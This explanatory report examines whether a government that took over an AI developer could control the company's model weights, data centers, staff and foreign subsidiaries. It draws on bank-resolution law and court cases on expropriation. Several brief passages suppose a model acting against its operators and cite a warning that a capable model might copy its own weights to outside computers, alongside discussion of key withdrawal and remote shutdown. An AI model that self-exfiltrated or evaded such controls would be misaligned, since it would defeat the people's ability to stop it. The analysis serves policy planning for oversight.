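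Authorities that recognize a foreign resolution need powers to enforce it. Under Article 94, these powers cover assets in their territory or under their law, and debts the bank has booked at a local branch. The authorities must also be able to complete a transfer of shares in a local subsidiary and to stop counterparties from cancelling contracts because of the resolution, as long as payments and deliveries continue.

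Article 95 allows an authority to refuse if it considers that one of these grounds applies:

- The resolution would harm financial stability in its own member state or another one.
- Independent action on a local branch is necessary to achieve the objectives of resolution.
- Creditors in the EU would not receive the same treatment as creditors in the home state with similar legal rights.
- Recognition or enforcement would have material consequences for public finances.
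- The effects would be contrary to national law.

By 2020 no court had interpreted these grounds. Guo argues for a narrow reading, pointing to words such as "adverse", "necessary" and "material". A narrow reading would suit the directive's purpose, but an authority deciding over a weekend with local banks under stress could easily find an adverse effect. The directive also leaves the detailed procedure to national law, so the time needed may differ between member states.

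An authority can act separately on a local branch if it has grounds to refuse recognition or if there is no foreign resolution to recognize. It must consider the action necessary in the public interest, and one of several other conditions must hold, such as the branch no longer meeting the terms of its license.

A subsidiary in the EU stays under the local authority's powers even if a foreign resolution changes who owns its shares. A 2019 reform also required foreign banking groups with at least two institutions in the EU and €40 billion in assets to put their EU business under an intermediate parent company there. Guo takes this as a sign that EU authorities intend to deal with local subsidiaries themselves.

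### The United Kingdom

Fewer authorities make the decision in Britain. Once notified of a foreign bank's resolution, the Bank of England must recognize it, refuse it or recognize part of it, and it needs the Treasury's approval whichever it chooses. Under section 89H of the *Banking Act 2009*, the two may refuse only if they are satisfied that a listed condition applies. The conditions closely follow the EU's, except that the last one concerns human rights law. The Bank of England's *International co-ordination* links the Bank's duty to Key Attribute 7.

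Under section 89I of the *Banking Act 2009*, a recognised foreign action has the same legal effects it would have if someone with proper authority had taken it under UK law. The Bank of England may also use its own powers to support the action.

English law governs many international bonds and loans. In the Gibbs case of 1890, the Court of Appeal held that a foreign bankruptcy does not release a debtor from a contract made and to be performed in England. English courts still follow the rule, and Guo warns that it could lead a court to disregard a foreign resolution of English-law debts. Section 89I appears to remove this obstacle for any action the Bank of England recognizes. If the Bank refused recognition, a bondholder could probably still sue in London for the full amount.

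### The United States

The United States has no comparable statute for recognizing a foreign bank resolution. Chapter 15 of its Bankruptcy Code allows a foreign insolvency official to ask an American court to recognize a foreign proceeding and restrain local creditors. But Chapter 15 excludes any foreign bank with a branch or similar licensed office in the United States, which rules out many of the international banks whose failure would matter most there. The outcome for an excluded bank's branch depends largely on the federal or state regulator that licensed it, which can take possession of the branch and wind it up separately.

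The United States relies on contract clauses instead. In 2017 federal regulators required global banks, including the American operations of foreign ones, to put recognition clauses into derivatives and similar contracts. Under these clauses, counterparties accept American resolution powers even if foreign law governs the contract, and they give up some rights to cancel when a company related to the bank fails.

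Those rules mainly help an American resolution to work abroad. A foreign resolution in the United States depends more on the industry protocol and bond terms. When a foreign bank sells bonds under New York law, the terms commonly include the buyer's consent to a bail-in by the bank's home authority. An American court can then enforce that consent without having to recognize a foreign order.

#### New shares for American investors

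Even with the buyer's consent, the bank may need to register the new shares with the SEC before issuing them. American law generally requires this before a company sells securities, unless an exemption applies, and a bail-in may count as a sale even though the bondholders have no choice.

Registration requires detailed, current financial information and can take weeks or months. An authority has to complete a bail-in within days, when even the bank may not know what it is worth, so the authority needs an exemption. One exemption covers exchanges between a company and its existing investors if the company pays nobody to solicit the exchange, but lawyers have to check each step of the bail-in against its terms. For example, if the authority first issues temporary certificates, those may need an exemption too.

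This was part of the remaining difficulty once the rest of the Credit Suisse plan was ready. The FSB has since set up a task force on securities law compliance, cross-border recognition and the practical steps of a bail-in. Its members come from resolution authorities and market regulators, and its chair is from the FDIC. In January 2026 the FSB said the group was exploring common problems and solutions, and planned to continue the work that year. In mid-2026 the FSB's list of guidance, *Crisis Management and Resolution*, still had no paper on bail-ins newer than one from December 2021.

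### Goldman Sachs v Novo Banco

Recognition is strongest within the EU, where a member state's reorganization of a bank takes effect in all the others, and host states cannot refuse recognition on public policy grounds. While the United Kingdom was still a member, a dispute over a Portuguese loan tested how much of the home state's law a host has to accept.

In June 2014 Oak Finance, a Luxembourg company, agreed to lend about $835 million to Banco Espírito Santo, a large Portuguese bank. English law governed the contract, and the English courts had exclusive jurisdiction. Oak paid out the money on 3 July. The bank made one repayment of about $53 million but was soon in serious trouble.

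On 3 August Portugal's central bank, acting as resolution authority, set up a bridge institution called Novo Banco and transferred selected assets and debts to it, apparently including the Oak loan. But Portuguese law prohibited the transfer of debts owed to anyone with more than 2 percent of the failed bank's shares. On 22 December the central bank decided that the Oak loan fell under this prohibition and had therefore never been transferred. A repayment due a week later went unpaid, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *Revisiting Goldman Sachs v Banco Novo [2018] UKSC 34*.

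The difference was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Novo Banco held the part of the business that the authorities wanted to preserve, and the old bank kept the rest. Goldman Sachs and other investors, including a New Zealand pension fund, had acquired Oak's rights. They sued Novo Banco in London, arguing that the August decision had made it the borrower and bound it to the contract's jurisdiction clause.

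The first judge agreed with them, relying on the 2014 directive's article on enforcing transfers in other member states. The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in 2016, relying on a 2001 EU directive that requires member states to apply a bank's reorganization in accordance with the home state's law. The UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld that result in July 2018 in *Goldman Sachs International v Novo Banco SA*.

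Lord Sumption, who gave the judgment, held that an English court could not recognize the August transfer while ignoring the December decision about what it had covered. The 2001 directive was meant to deal with all of a bank's assets and debts in a single process, which would be impossible if a debt belonged to one company in Portugal and to another in England. Both sides accepted that the December decision was conclusive in Portuguese law until a Portuguese court set it aside. The English court therefore had to treat the loan as never having been transferred to Novo Banco, so Novo Banco had never been a party to the jurisdiction clause.

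The investors also argued that the December decision was provisional, because they were challenging it in the Portuguese administrative courts. Lord Sumption rejected this too. Under the directives, only the home state's authorities and courts decide on the reorganization, and an appeal does not automatically suspend it. The English court did not decide whether the central bank had interpreted its own law correctly. A law firm's commentary on JD Supra noted that the investors were continuing their case in Portugal and that, if they won, the loan dispute might return to the English courts.

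Only Portuguese law could have made Novo Banco the borrower, so the investors needed the English court to recognise one Portuguese decision and reject the next. Lord Sumption observed that, without the EU rules, English law normally disregards foreign measures that alter an English-law debt. On that approach, the loan would probably have stayed with the old bank anyway.

The United Kingdom has since left the EU and treats EU member states as third countries, so a similar Portuguese resolution today would go to the Bank of England for a decision under section 89H.

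### The kind of case these rules fit

A German court took a much narrower view of the EU rules in 2015. Austria had passed a law cancelling or suspending some debts of Hypo Alpe Adria, a failed bank by then held by a company called HETA. BayernLB, a German bank that was both a shareholder and a lender, challenged the law in Munich. The court did not regard the law as a resolution, so it refused to recognize it. The law did not, in the court's view, aim to recapitalize the bank, and it came from a legislature instead of an administrative authority.

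Guo criticizes the first reason because separating a bank's bad assets can be part of restructuring it. No higher court settled the matter, because Austria's constitutional court struck down the law for discriminating between bondholders and the Munich judgment was later set aside. Even so, the case shows that a host court may ask what kind of action the foreign state has taken before it applies the recognition rules. A court could ask the same question if a state took over an AI developer through a special statute.

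A request to recognise the takeover of an AI developer would probably fail at an earlier stage, because these rules cover only certain kinds of firm. According to the *Banking Act 2009 Special Resolution Regime Code of Practice* (2025), the UK regime applies to banks, building societies, certain investment firms and companies in banking groups. The Key Attributes extend to unregulated companies that are important to a financial group, so they could cover a bank's technology subsidiary. An independent AI developer would fall outside these rules, and the Bank of England would have no duty to answer a foreign government's notice about it.

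The rules also rely on countries having similar powers. The EU defines a foreign resolution as action to manage a bank's failure, with objectives and expected results comparable to those of an EU resolution. Most members of the FSB now have laws broadly in line with the Key Attributes, so a British official who receives a foreign bail-in order knows what it is meant to do and roughly what safeguards creditors have. Host states have no comparable law on taking over AI developers. The developer might also be solvent, whereas resolution is for firms that are no longer viable or are unlikely to remain viable.

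Cooperation between bank authorities also rests on a shared purpose. Home and host authorities both want to keep payments running and contain panic, and they mostly disagree about who should bear the losses. The grounds for refusal therefore largely concern financial stability, creditors and public money. British law already makes an exception for banks connected with a hostile state. Since December 2022, under an exclusion noted in the *Banking Act 2009*, the Bank of England has had no duty to decide on the resolution of a bank subject to the UK's Russia sanctions. If a government took over an AI developer for national security reasons, the host state might regard that government's control of the model weights as the main danger.

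## What a takeover of an AI developer would have to reach

Bank resolution rules would not cover an independent AI developer, so a government that took one over would have to secure each part of the business separately. An invented company, called the example developer, illustrates what that involves.

The parent is a Delaware company with its headquarters in California. It trains the models, owns the weights and does most of its computing in the United States. A subsidiary in London employs 300 researchers, and another in Dublin signs the contracts with customers in the European Union. The group also rents computing power in Norway and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where it runs copies of its main model for users. Each subsidiary also keeps a copy on local servers. The employees come from dozens of countries. The United States is the home state, and Britain, Ireland, Norway and the UAE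 are host states.

### Where real developers operate

Each feature of the example developer resembles something that real companies have built or announced. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied for a stock market listing in October 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the parent is a Delaware company based in San Francisco. Anthropic's privacy notice lists seven other companies in the group, including Irish, Swiss, French, Japanese and German ones. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that Milan would be its sixth European office, alongside London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich. It also plans to add 200 jobs in sales, engineering and finance in Dublin by 2027, according to *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026) by IDA Ireland, the Irish state's investment agency.

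OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, splits its European users between two companies. Its *Europe Terms of Use* assign residents of Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) to an Irish subsidiary, and UK residents to a Delaware company. Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) divides business customers in a similar way. A French firm therefore contracts with an Irish company, while a British firm contracts with an American one, which a US takeover would reach directly.

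London is a center for research as well as sales. OpenAI had around 30 researchers there in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the London staff would "own key components" of its most advanced work. By April OpenAI employed about 200 people in London across all roles and had found an office with room for 544 from 2027 (RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*). Google DeepMind has about 2,000 employees in the UK. If the US government took over Google's AI business, many of its leading researchers would be in another country.

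The closest parallel to the Norwegian site is a 230-megawatt campus near Narvik, in the far north. It belongs to Nscale, a London cloud company. Nscale (2026) announced in April that it would add more than 30,000 Nvidia chips there for Microsoft. OpenAI had been in talks to use the campus but never reached an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). A government relying on a year-old list of OpenAI's announced sites would have looked for the company's models in the wrong place.

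The Emirati AI company G42 is building a data center cluster in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and the American company Oracle will operate (mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025)). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives the planned size as one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026. Builders have finished the first stage's two buildings and are preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

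*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces AI's supply chain through minerals, energy, chips, networks, data and skilled people, and concludes that almost no country could control all of it. The paper is about national self-sufficiency, but a government planning to take over an AI developer would have the same problem.

### What the government wants from the takeover

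A government's aim determines how much of the business it needs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that ownership is a poor guide to state control of AI, and focuses instead on who has custody of a model, who decides on its release and who gets access to it.

A government might want to keep a service running because hospitals, companies and public agencies depend on it. Host states could share this aim. The Stargate UAE agreement includes plans to use OpenAI's tools in Emirati government, energy and health care, and to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

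The state might instead want to stop a dangerous model, for example one that helps people make biological weapons or that has begun to act against its operators' instructions. To succeed, it would have to ensure that no copy runs anywhere.

Or the state might want to use the model itself, perhaps to find weaknesses in an adversary's software. It would then need a copy of the weights, enough chips to run them and people who know how.

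### Model weights

Suppose the example developer's main model has one trillion parameters and stores each in one byte. The weights then take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them all over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes a little over 13 minutes.

The developer needs many copies of the weights. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among a group of chips, and each group holds the complete weights in working memory. If the Norwegian site has 500 such groups, it has 500 copies in memory and at least one more in storage. There may also be backups, saved versions from earlier stages of training, and compressed versions that need less computing power. A cloud company that sells access to the model on its own platform may hold copies too. Developers do not normally publish these details, and a large company may not have a complete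 list of its copies.

Encryption makes copies easier to control. The developer can scramble the stored weights so that they are useless without a secret key. When a server starts the model, it requests the key from a separate system, which checks that the server has permission. The server then unscrambles the weights and loads them into memory. If the parent runs the key system from California, a US government in charge of the parent could refuse all further requests from Norway within minutes, without Norway's agreement.

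Withdrawing the decryption key would prevent servers from loading the weights, but servers that had already loaded them could keep running until someone stopped them. The cloud company might also have the key, or be able to read the weights from its machines' memory. Some newer chips encrypt their memory to prevent this, but the protection depends on the hardware and on how well people set it up. Any unencrypted copies made earlier would also remain usable.

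Because weights can be copied, a government that takes possession of them also may not have sole control. When a custodian transfers a failed bank's bonds to a new owner, the old owner no longer has them, but if the US government takes a copy of the weights from a server in California, the copies in London and Abu Dhabi still work. The government could search every server it knows of and still be unable to show that no other copy exists. Theft is a real possibility, since *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help.

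The United States could act at once on copies of the weights within its borders, and often on foreign copies that the parent company can manage remotely. It would need the host state's help to search a building, seize a drive or confirm a deletion abroad. Without that help, it would have to rely on data retrieved remotely from the servers. A foreign court might also have to decide where the weights are legally located, which may not be where the servers are.

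### Data centers

Several organizations usually share control of a data center. At Narvik, Nscale owns the site, Microsoft is the tenant, and a separate company, Nordscale Operations, is to manage the facilities. Nscale (2026) announced in July that its Norwegian subsidiary would hold 51 percent of Nordscale Operations and the regional energy group Nordkraft 49 percent. Nordkraft also owns the local power grid, and its shareholders are nearby municipalities and a Swedish energy company.

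If the example developer rented computing at a similar site, each party could do something different:

- The grid company could cut off the electricity. This would stop every customer's work at the site, including models that nobody considered dangerous.
- The company managing the facilities could shut down a single hall. It would also control the doors, so it could admit police officers or turn away visitors from the American parent.
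- The cloud company that owns the chips could lock the developer out of them and rent them to someone else.
- The developer could stop its own software from California without asking anyone in Norway.

The developer's remote command would be the fastest way to stop the model. But Norway could order the cloud company to preserve the stored copy as evidence, or to keep the service running for local users. American officials have no police powers in Norway, so they could not enter the building to prevent this.

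To keep the service running, the US government would need the cloud company as a willing supplier. Cloud contracts may let the supplier cancel if control of the customer changes. Bank authorities can suspend such rights in derivatives contracts, but nobody can suspend them in cloud contracts, so a worried cloud company could cancel.

The government's position is stronger at home. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities for national defense. The president might use it to reserve so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train an advanced model. Whether this would work is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Even if it did, the law would be of little use against a British cloud company's chips in Norway.

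Cloud companies can also influence a government's decision to act. The Cairo Review says they hold control alongside developers and governments, citing reports that Amazon's cloud division alerted officials before the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026.

#### American chips in the UAE

The terms on which the United States allows the export of advanced chips give it more influence over the Emirati site. G42 is to build and operate the larger campus around Stargate UAE with American partners, and the campus's computing power is only for large American cloud companies and other approved providers (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The Department of Commerce also imposed security and reporting requirements when it let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips (*Statement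 on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

An American rule that took effect in July 2026 is more specific. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that advanced chips bound for the UAE still need a license unless the recipient and all the users are on an approved list. The list includes OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Approval for the two Emirati companies on the list lapses on 6 April 2027 unless they obtain a new authorization or "become US companies", a phrase the rule does not define.

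Washington can use this to press the UAE, which wants more chips. It would be little help in an emergency, because refusing future deliveries does not turn off the machines already in place. The rule also covers transfers between users inside the country, but Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry, are on the approved list. If the UAE moved the developer's chips to one of its own ministries, the licensing requirement might not block the transfer, although other American restrictions on use would still apply.

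The US government could give orders to Oracle or OpenAI as operators of such a site, but the land, guards and electricity supply would remain under Emirati authority. If the UAE refused to help, American operators might still be able to switch off the software, but they could not remove the machines or keep others away from them.

War could defeat all of these plans. Iranian missile and drone attacks on Gulf states in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, whose services were still disrupted in September. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the UAE has since been redesigning the Abu Dhabi campus as a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Splitting up the campus would make it easier to keep a service running after an attack, but it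 would also give inspectors more places to search for copies of a model.

### Staff

New management can tell employees to stop a training run, hand over their security keys or leave the stored weights alone, and can dismiss those who refuse a lawful instruction. A court can order employees to return company property and keep secrets, but none of these powers makes anyone do good research.

Courts will not normally force people to stay in a job. A 1992 British statute forbids courts to order an employee to work, and the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude. An unhappy researcher can therefore give notice and leave. The researcher would still have duties of confidentiality but would also still know how to train models, and competitors would probably make offers, as Lehman's competitors did to its London staff.

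China's government has more power over its companies than the American government does, but The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized Chinese developer could still fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state computing. The risk is probably greater in the United States, where researchers can leave more easily.

The US government would also have limited power over researchers who are abroad or who leave the country. It could ask an American researcher in London to come home and could revoke their passport, but it could not detain anyone in Britain. It would have to request extradition, which requires a criminal charge and takes months or longer. A British researcher in California could fly to London unless the US government had legal authority to hold them.

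Nationality rules could exclude people the government needs. Normally, only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. Suppose the example developer has 1,000 technical employees in the United States, 400 of them foreign nationals. If the government classified the most advanced model and allowed only cleared staff to work on it, those 400 would lose access immediately. Many of the other 600 would have to wait for clearances.

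Export law has a similar effect, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A rule from January 2025 would have brought the weights of some advanced models under export control. In May 2025 the US announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in July 2026 a senior official told Congress that there would be no replacement, Morgan Lewis reports. A government could still issue an order restricting foreigners' access to one developer's models.

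Each aim requires different people. Shutting down the known servers may take only a handful of administrators with the right permissions. Keeping a service running requires engineers on call day and night. Adapting a model to military work or training its successor requires many more specialists, and the 300 researchers in London might be essential. The British government could let a US-controlled company keep employing them, but neither government could make them stay.

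### Subsidiaries

Control of a subsidiary starts with control of its parent, which may be difficult to gain by buying shares. Under the structure described in Anthropic's filing, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses most of the directors. After the listing, a company owned by the founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. A government that bought shares on the stock market would therefore gain little power. It would need the consent of the trust and the founders' company, or a legal order that overrode them.

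A government that controlled the parent could use the parent's rights as shareholder of the subsidiaries. British and Irish law generally let a sole shareholder replace the directors. Lehman's parent lost this power over its London subsidiary when that subsidiary became insolvent, but a parent ordinarily keeps it while the subsidiary is solvent.

The new directors would still have duties to the company. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires them to exercise independent judgment and to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. When the parent is the only shareholder, that usually means following its wishes, but the parent cannot authorize them to break British law. If it told them to exclude all non-American researchers from a project, for example, they would have to consider the Equality Act 2010, which restricts discrimination by nationality.

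British ministers could also intervene under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them block or set conditions on a change of control over a company in a sensitive field such as AI. They might also ask a court to keep the London copy of the weights where it is. If the court agreed, the American parent would own the company's shares, but the company could not send it the weights.

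An Irish company normally needs at least one director who lives in the European Economic Area (EEA), unless it buys a bond or proves a continuing link with the Irish economy. If a US-run parent dismissed the whole Dublin board, it would probably have to appoint at least one replacement who lives in the EEA. The Irish company might also be unable to send customer data to American officials on request. OpenAI's *Law Enforcement Policy* (2024) says its Irish subsidiary may answer a foreign legal demand for user data only where this is consistent with Irish and EU law.

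The Irish subsidiary has the European customers, but it has little to sell them without the parent's models, and the US government could cut off its access to those. Ireland could protect the contracts and the data, but it could not quickly replace an advanced model. If the aim is to keep the service running, this dependence gives both sides a reason to bargain. The dependence matters less if the United States is trying to remove a copy that already runs on servers in Dublin.

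The following table applies this analysis to the example developer after a US takeover of the parent.

| Asset | Who can act at once | Whose help the US needs | What fails without that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on American servers | United States | Nobody's abroad | Nothing at home, but copies elsewhere still work |
| Weights on foreign servers | United States, by remote command; host state, on site | Host state and cloud company | Search, seizure and proof of deletion |
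| Data center in Norway | Norway; the parent can stop its own software | Norway, the cloud company and the power supplier | Entry to the site and continued service |
| Data center in the UAE | UAE; the United States through American operators | UAE and its power suppliers | Physical control of the chips and continued service |
| Staff in the United States | United States, over access and secrets | The employees themselves | Skilled work, if they resign |
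| Staff in London | Britain; the parent through local managers | Britain and the employees | Research, and any transfer of staff to the US |
| British subsidiary | The parent, as shareholder; Britain | Britain, if ministers or courts intervene | Transfer of the local weights and research |
| Irish subsidiary | The parent, as shareholder; Ireland | Ireland, for local orders and data | Access to customer data and stable service in the EU |

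### Why stopping a model is hardest

The US government could probably begin using the model without foreign help, because the parent company has the weights, chips and engineers on American soil. If Norway or the UAE refused to cooperate, the government would lose computing power, and if Britain refused, it would lose research, but it would still have the American copy. Becoming the only user would be much harder, because the government would also have to stop everyone else from running their copies.

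Keeping the service running requires some foreign help, but one host state's refusal would not necessarily stop it. Suppose the Norwegian and Emirati sites could each handle all the developer's users outside the United States, and that each host state has a 0.9 probability of cooperating. If their decisions are independent, the probability that both refuse is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so the service would have at least one site with a probability of 0.99. In practice, the government would also have to pay the suppliers and keep enough engineers, and the site taking on the extra users would need spare chips.

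To stop the model, the government needs every state with a copy to comply. Suppose there are copies in five foreign states: the example developer's four host states and Japan, where a cloud company keeps a backup. The United States has dealt with its own copies and needs each of the five to find and disable the copies on its territory. If each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all of them comply is

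0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The attempt would therefore fail about two times in five, even though each state is very likely to help. With ten states, the probability of success would drop to about 0.35. The US would need each of five states to comply with a probability of about 0.99 to have a 0.95 probability of success.

The 0.9 is an invented figure, and real governments would probably not decide independently. Allies might follow one another's lead, and if all five always made the same choice, the probability that all complied would be 0.9. But one state might also see an advantage in refusing when the others agreed, because it would then have the only working copy outside the United States. In the worst case, no two states would ever refuse together, and the probability that all complied would be 0.5. So if each state complies with probability 0.9, the joint probability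 is between 0.5 and 0.9, however the decisions are related.

Remote controls could improve these odds. If the parent can stop the servers and withdraw the keys while operating from California, a host state's refusal matters only when someone in that state has a usable copy of the model and the ability to run it. This is a reason to set up the key system long before a crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government-run AI project let both its leaders and its technical staff trigger an emergency pause, but a pause works only on machines that the project controls.

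There might be copies that no state knows about. A thief could have taken one before the takeover, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently capable model might copy its own weights to outside computers. If there were an independent 0.1 chance that such a copy existed, the probability of stopping the model in the five-state example would drop from 0.59 to 0.53. Even if all five governments cooperated fully, there would still be a 0.1 chance of failure.

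## When foreign courts accept a state's seizure of a company

A government that takes over an AI developer may have to defend the takeover in foreign courts, where former shareholders, dismissed directors or a cloud company could dispute who now controls the business. No court has ruled on such a case, but judges have decided disputes about seized plywood, sugar, aircraft and gold for more than a century. They usually accept a state's seizure of property that was in its territory at the time, but not of property elsewhere.

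### Property at home and abroad

In June 1918 the Soviet government declared Russia's mechanized woodworking factories state property. In January 1919 its agents seized a factory owned by the Luther company, along with the plywood stored there. A Soviet trade delegate later sold about 1,500 cubic metres of the plywood to a London firm, and Luther sued the firm when the plywood reached England.

Luther won at first because Britain had not recognized the Soviet government. The Foreign Office recognized it before the appeal, and in *Luther v Sagor* (1921) the English Court of Appeal ruled for the buyer. The judges applied the recognition to everything the Soviet government had done since it took power in 1917. Luther also argued that the decree was too immoral for an English court to respect. Lord Justice Bankes called this "a bold proposition". The wood had been in Russia when Russian law changed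 its owner, so the buyer had good title.

Under the act of state doctrine, American courts do not examine the validity of a recognized foreign government's public acts on its own territory. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino*. An American broker had agreed to buy sugar from a Cuban company owned mostly by Americans. Cuba nationalized the company in August 1960, while the sugar was still in Cuba. To get the cargo released, the broker promised to pay a Cuban state bank, but then withheld the money for the old owners. The court applied the doctrine in the bank's favor. It held that American judges should not examine the validity of such a seizure, even if it broke customary international law, unless a treaty or similar agreement supplied a clear rule.

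Congress objected and passed the Second Hickenlooper Amendment later that year. The amendment bars American courts from using the doctrine to avoid deciding claims to property that a foreign state took after 1 January 1959 in breach of international law. The president can restore the doctrine in a particular case by telling the court that foreign policy requires it. The Cuban bank lost when the sugar case returned to the lower courts. In another Cuban dispute, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1972, the trial judge thought Congress had in effect overruled *Sabbatino*, but the appeals court disagreed. Courts have since mostly confined the amendment to property that has come to the United States, or its proceeds.

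Suppose another country seized an American-owned AI developer without compensation and copied the model weights to a rented data center in Texas. The old owners could ask an American court for that copy, and because of the amendment, the foreign government might not be able to rely on the act of state doctrine.

Property that was never inside the seizing state is easier to protect. Revolutionaries killed King Faisal II of Iraq on 14 July 1958, and five days later the new government confiscated all the dynasty's property. Quimbee's *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* reports that the king had $55,925 in a New York bank account and over 4,000 shares in a Canadian investment trust. Iraq sued for both in New York and lost in 1965. American courts give effect to a foreign seizure of property in the United States only if it fits American law and policy. Iraq's confiscation failed that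 test because it came without compensation. Syfert's *Repub. Of Iraq v. First Nat'l City Bank* records that courts were still quoting the test half a century later.

### Taking the parent's shares

A state can avoid much of this territorial limit by taking over the parent company at home. The parent still owns its foreign subsidiaries, so the state controls them through the parent.

The leading English decision is the House of Lords' *Williams and Humbert Ltd v W. & H. Trade Marks (Jersey) Ltd* (1985). In June 1983 Spain compulsorily acquired all the shares in Rumasa, a family-owned group with banks and sherry businesses, saying that the group's reckless expansion threatened the economy. The law provided for compensation. Rumasa owned Williams & Humbert, an English company that sold Dry Sack sherry. Once the Spanish state controlled it, the English company sued members of the family and a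 Jersey company, alleging that the family had improperly diverted the Dry Sack trade mark. Rumasa and two Spanish banks brought a second case over $46 million that they said had been taken from one of the banks.

The defendants denied wrongdoing and argued that, in any case, an English court should not help Spain enforce a confiscation. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously refused to let them use that defense. Lord Templeman gave the example of Britain seizing an English company that owned a railway between Dieppe and Paris. The company would still own the railway, and only its shareholders would have changed. Similarly, Spain had taken shares in a Spanish company, while the English company still owned whatever claim it had to the trade mark.

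Lord Templeman added that the French government could still use its own powers to take the railway. A state that acquires the parent of an AI developer gets only a shareholder's rights over the subsidiaries. Those rights may be weaker than they seem, as Turkey found when it took over a gold-mining group.

#### A founder with a veto

In 2014 the Turkish company Koza Altin put £60 million into a new English subsidiary, Koza Ltd, and received all its ordinary shares. Police searched the group's headquarters on 1 September 2015. Ten days later Koza Ltd issued two special shares to its founder, Akin Ipek, and his brother, which gave their holders a veto over any change of directors. In October a Turkish judge put trustees in charge of the parent during a criminal investigation. Ipek denies the accusations and says they are political.

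The trustees tried to remove Ipek from the English board in 2016. He argued that English courts should not let them act for the parent, because they owed their positions to a corrupt judgment. The Court of Appeal rejected his argument in *Koza Ltd & Anor. v Koza Altin Işletmeleri AS* (2022), but accepted that an English court can refuse to recognize directors appointed under a corrupt foreign judgment, even if they validly hold office under the law of the parent's home country. By then, however, a Turkish decree had given the trustees' powers to a state fund, which had appointed a new board. The new directors' authority came from legislation and executive acts, which English courts question only in extreme cases. The Turkish Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights had also rejected Ipek's complaints.

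The parent had won the dispute over authority but still could not replace its subsidiary's director. By the time of the High Court's decision in *Koza Altin İşletmeleri AŞ v Koza Ltd & Anor* (2025), the two sides had made 25 applications and been through 17 hearings in the High Court, four in the Court of Appeal and one in the Supreme Court. Ipek was still the sole director and held the one remaining special share. Koza Ltd had transferred 99 percent of its interest in its main mining project, in Alaska, to a Delaware subsidiary for $100. English judges responded by tightening the restrictions on the company, which for a time needed permission from a court or the parent's agreement for most payments of £2,500 or more.

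In September 2025 the High Court declined to wind up Koza Ltd without a full trial. Ipek had promised to stop disputing the authority of the parent's directors, so the parent could now give him lawful instructions by shareholder resolution. The parent still could not remove him while the veto stood, although it disputes that the special share is valid.

The founders of an AI developer could prepare in the same way if they saw a takeover coming. Court-ordered spending limits would then give the new owner little protection. Koza Altin complained that Ipek had used up most of Koza Ltd's liquid assets despite such limits, and a director could copy model weights in minutes without spending anything.

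### Grounds for refusal

A foreign court can refuse to recognize a seizure, even one on the seizing state's own territory, if it offends the public policy of the court's country, meaning its most basic principles of justice. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraqi forces took ten Kuwait Airways aircraft and flew them to Iraq. Iraq's Resolution 369 then dissolved the airline and transferred all its assets to the state-owned Iraqi Airways, according to a judgment published by the National Archives. The aircraft were in Iraq when the resolution took effect, so the territorial rule alone would have favored Iraqi Airways.

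In 2002 the House of Lords refused to accept the transfer. Quimbee's *Kuwait Airways Corp. v. Iraqi Airways Co* notes that the United Nations Security Council had condemned the invasion and called on states not to recognize the annexation. According to Blackstone Chambers, the court found that recognition would be contrary to English public policy and Britain's obligations under the UN Charter.

English judges rarely apply this exception. In the Koza case, the Court of Appeal said that it requires something very flagrant, such as Iraq's seizure of the aircraft or the Nazi law that stripped Jews of their German nationality. It noted that an earlier court had refused to extend the exception to expropriation without compensation. English courts would probably recognise an American takeover of a developer even if the shareholders thought the price was far too low.

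#### Yukos in the Netherlands

Dutch courts refused to accept the sale of a Russian company's Dutch subsidiary by a liquidator appointed in Russia. The parent, Yukos Oil, went bankrupt in 2006 after enormous tax demands. Its liquidator tried to replace the directors of the Dutch subsidiary, Yukos Finance. The directors sued in Amsterdam and won the first round in October 2007 (Ashfords' *Dutch Supreme Court confirms Yukos bankruptcy cannot be recognised in the Netherlands*). While the case was pending, the liquidator had auctioned the subsidiary's shares in Moscow to a Russian company, Promneftstroy, for $307 million.

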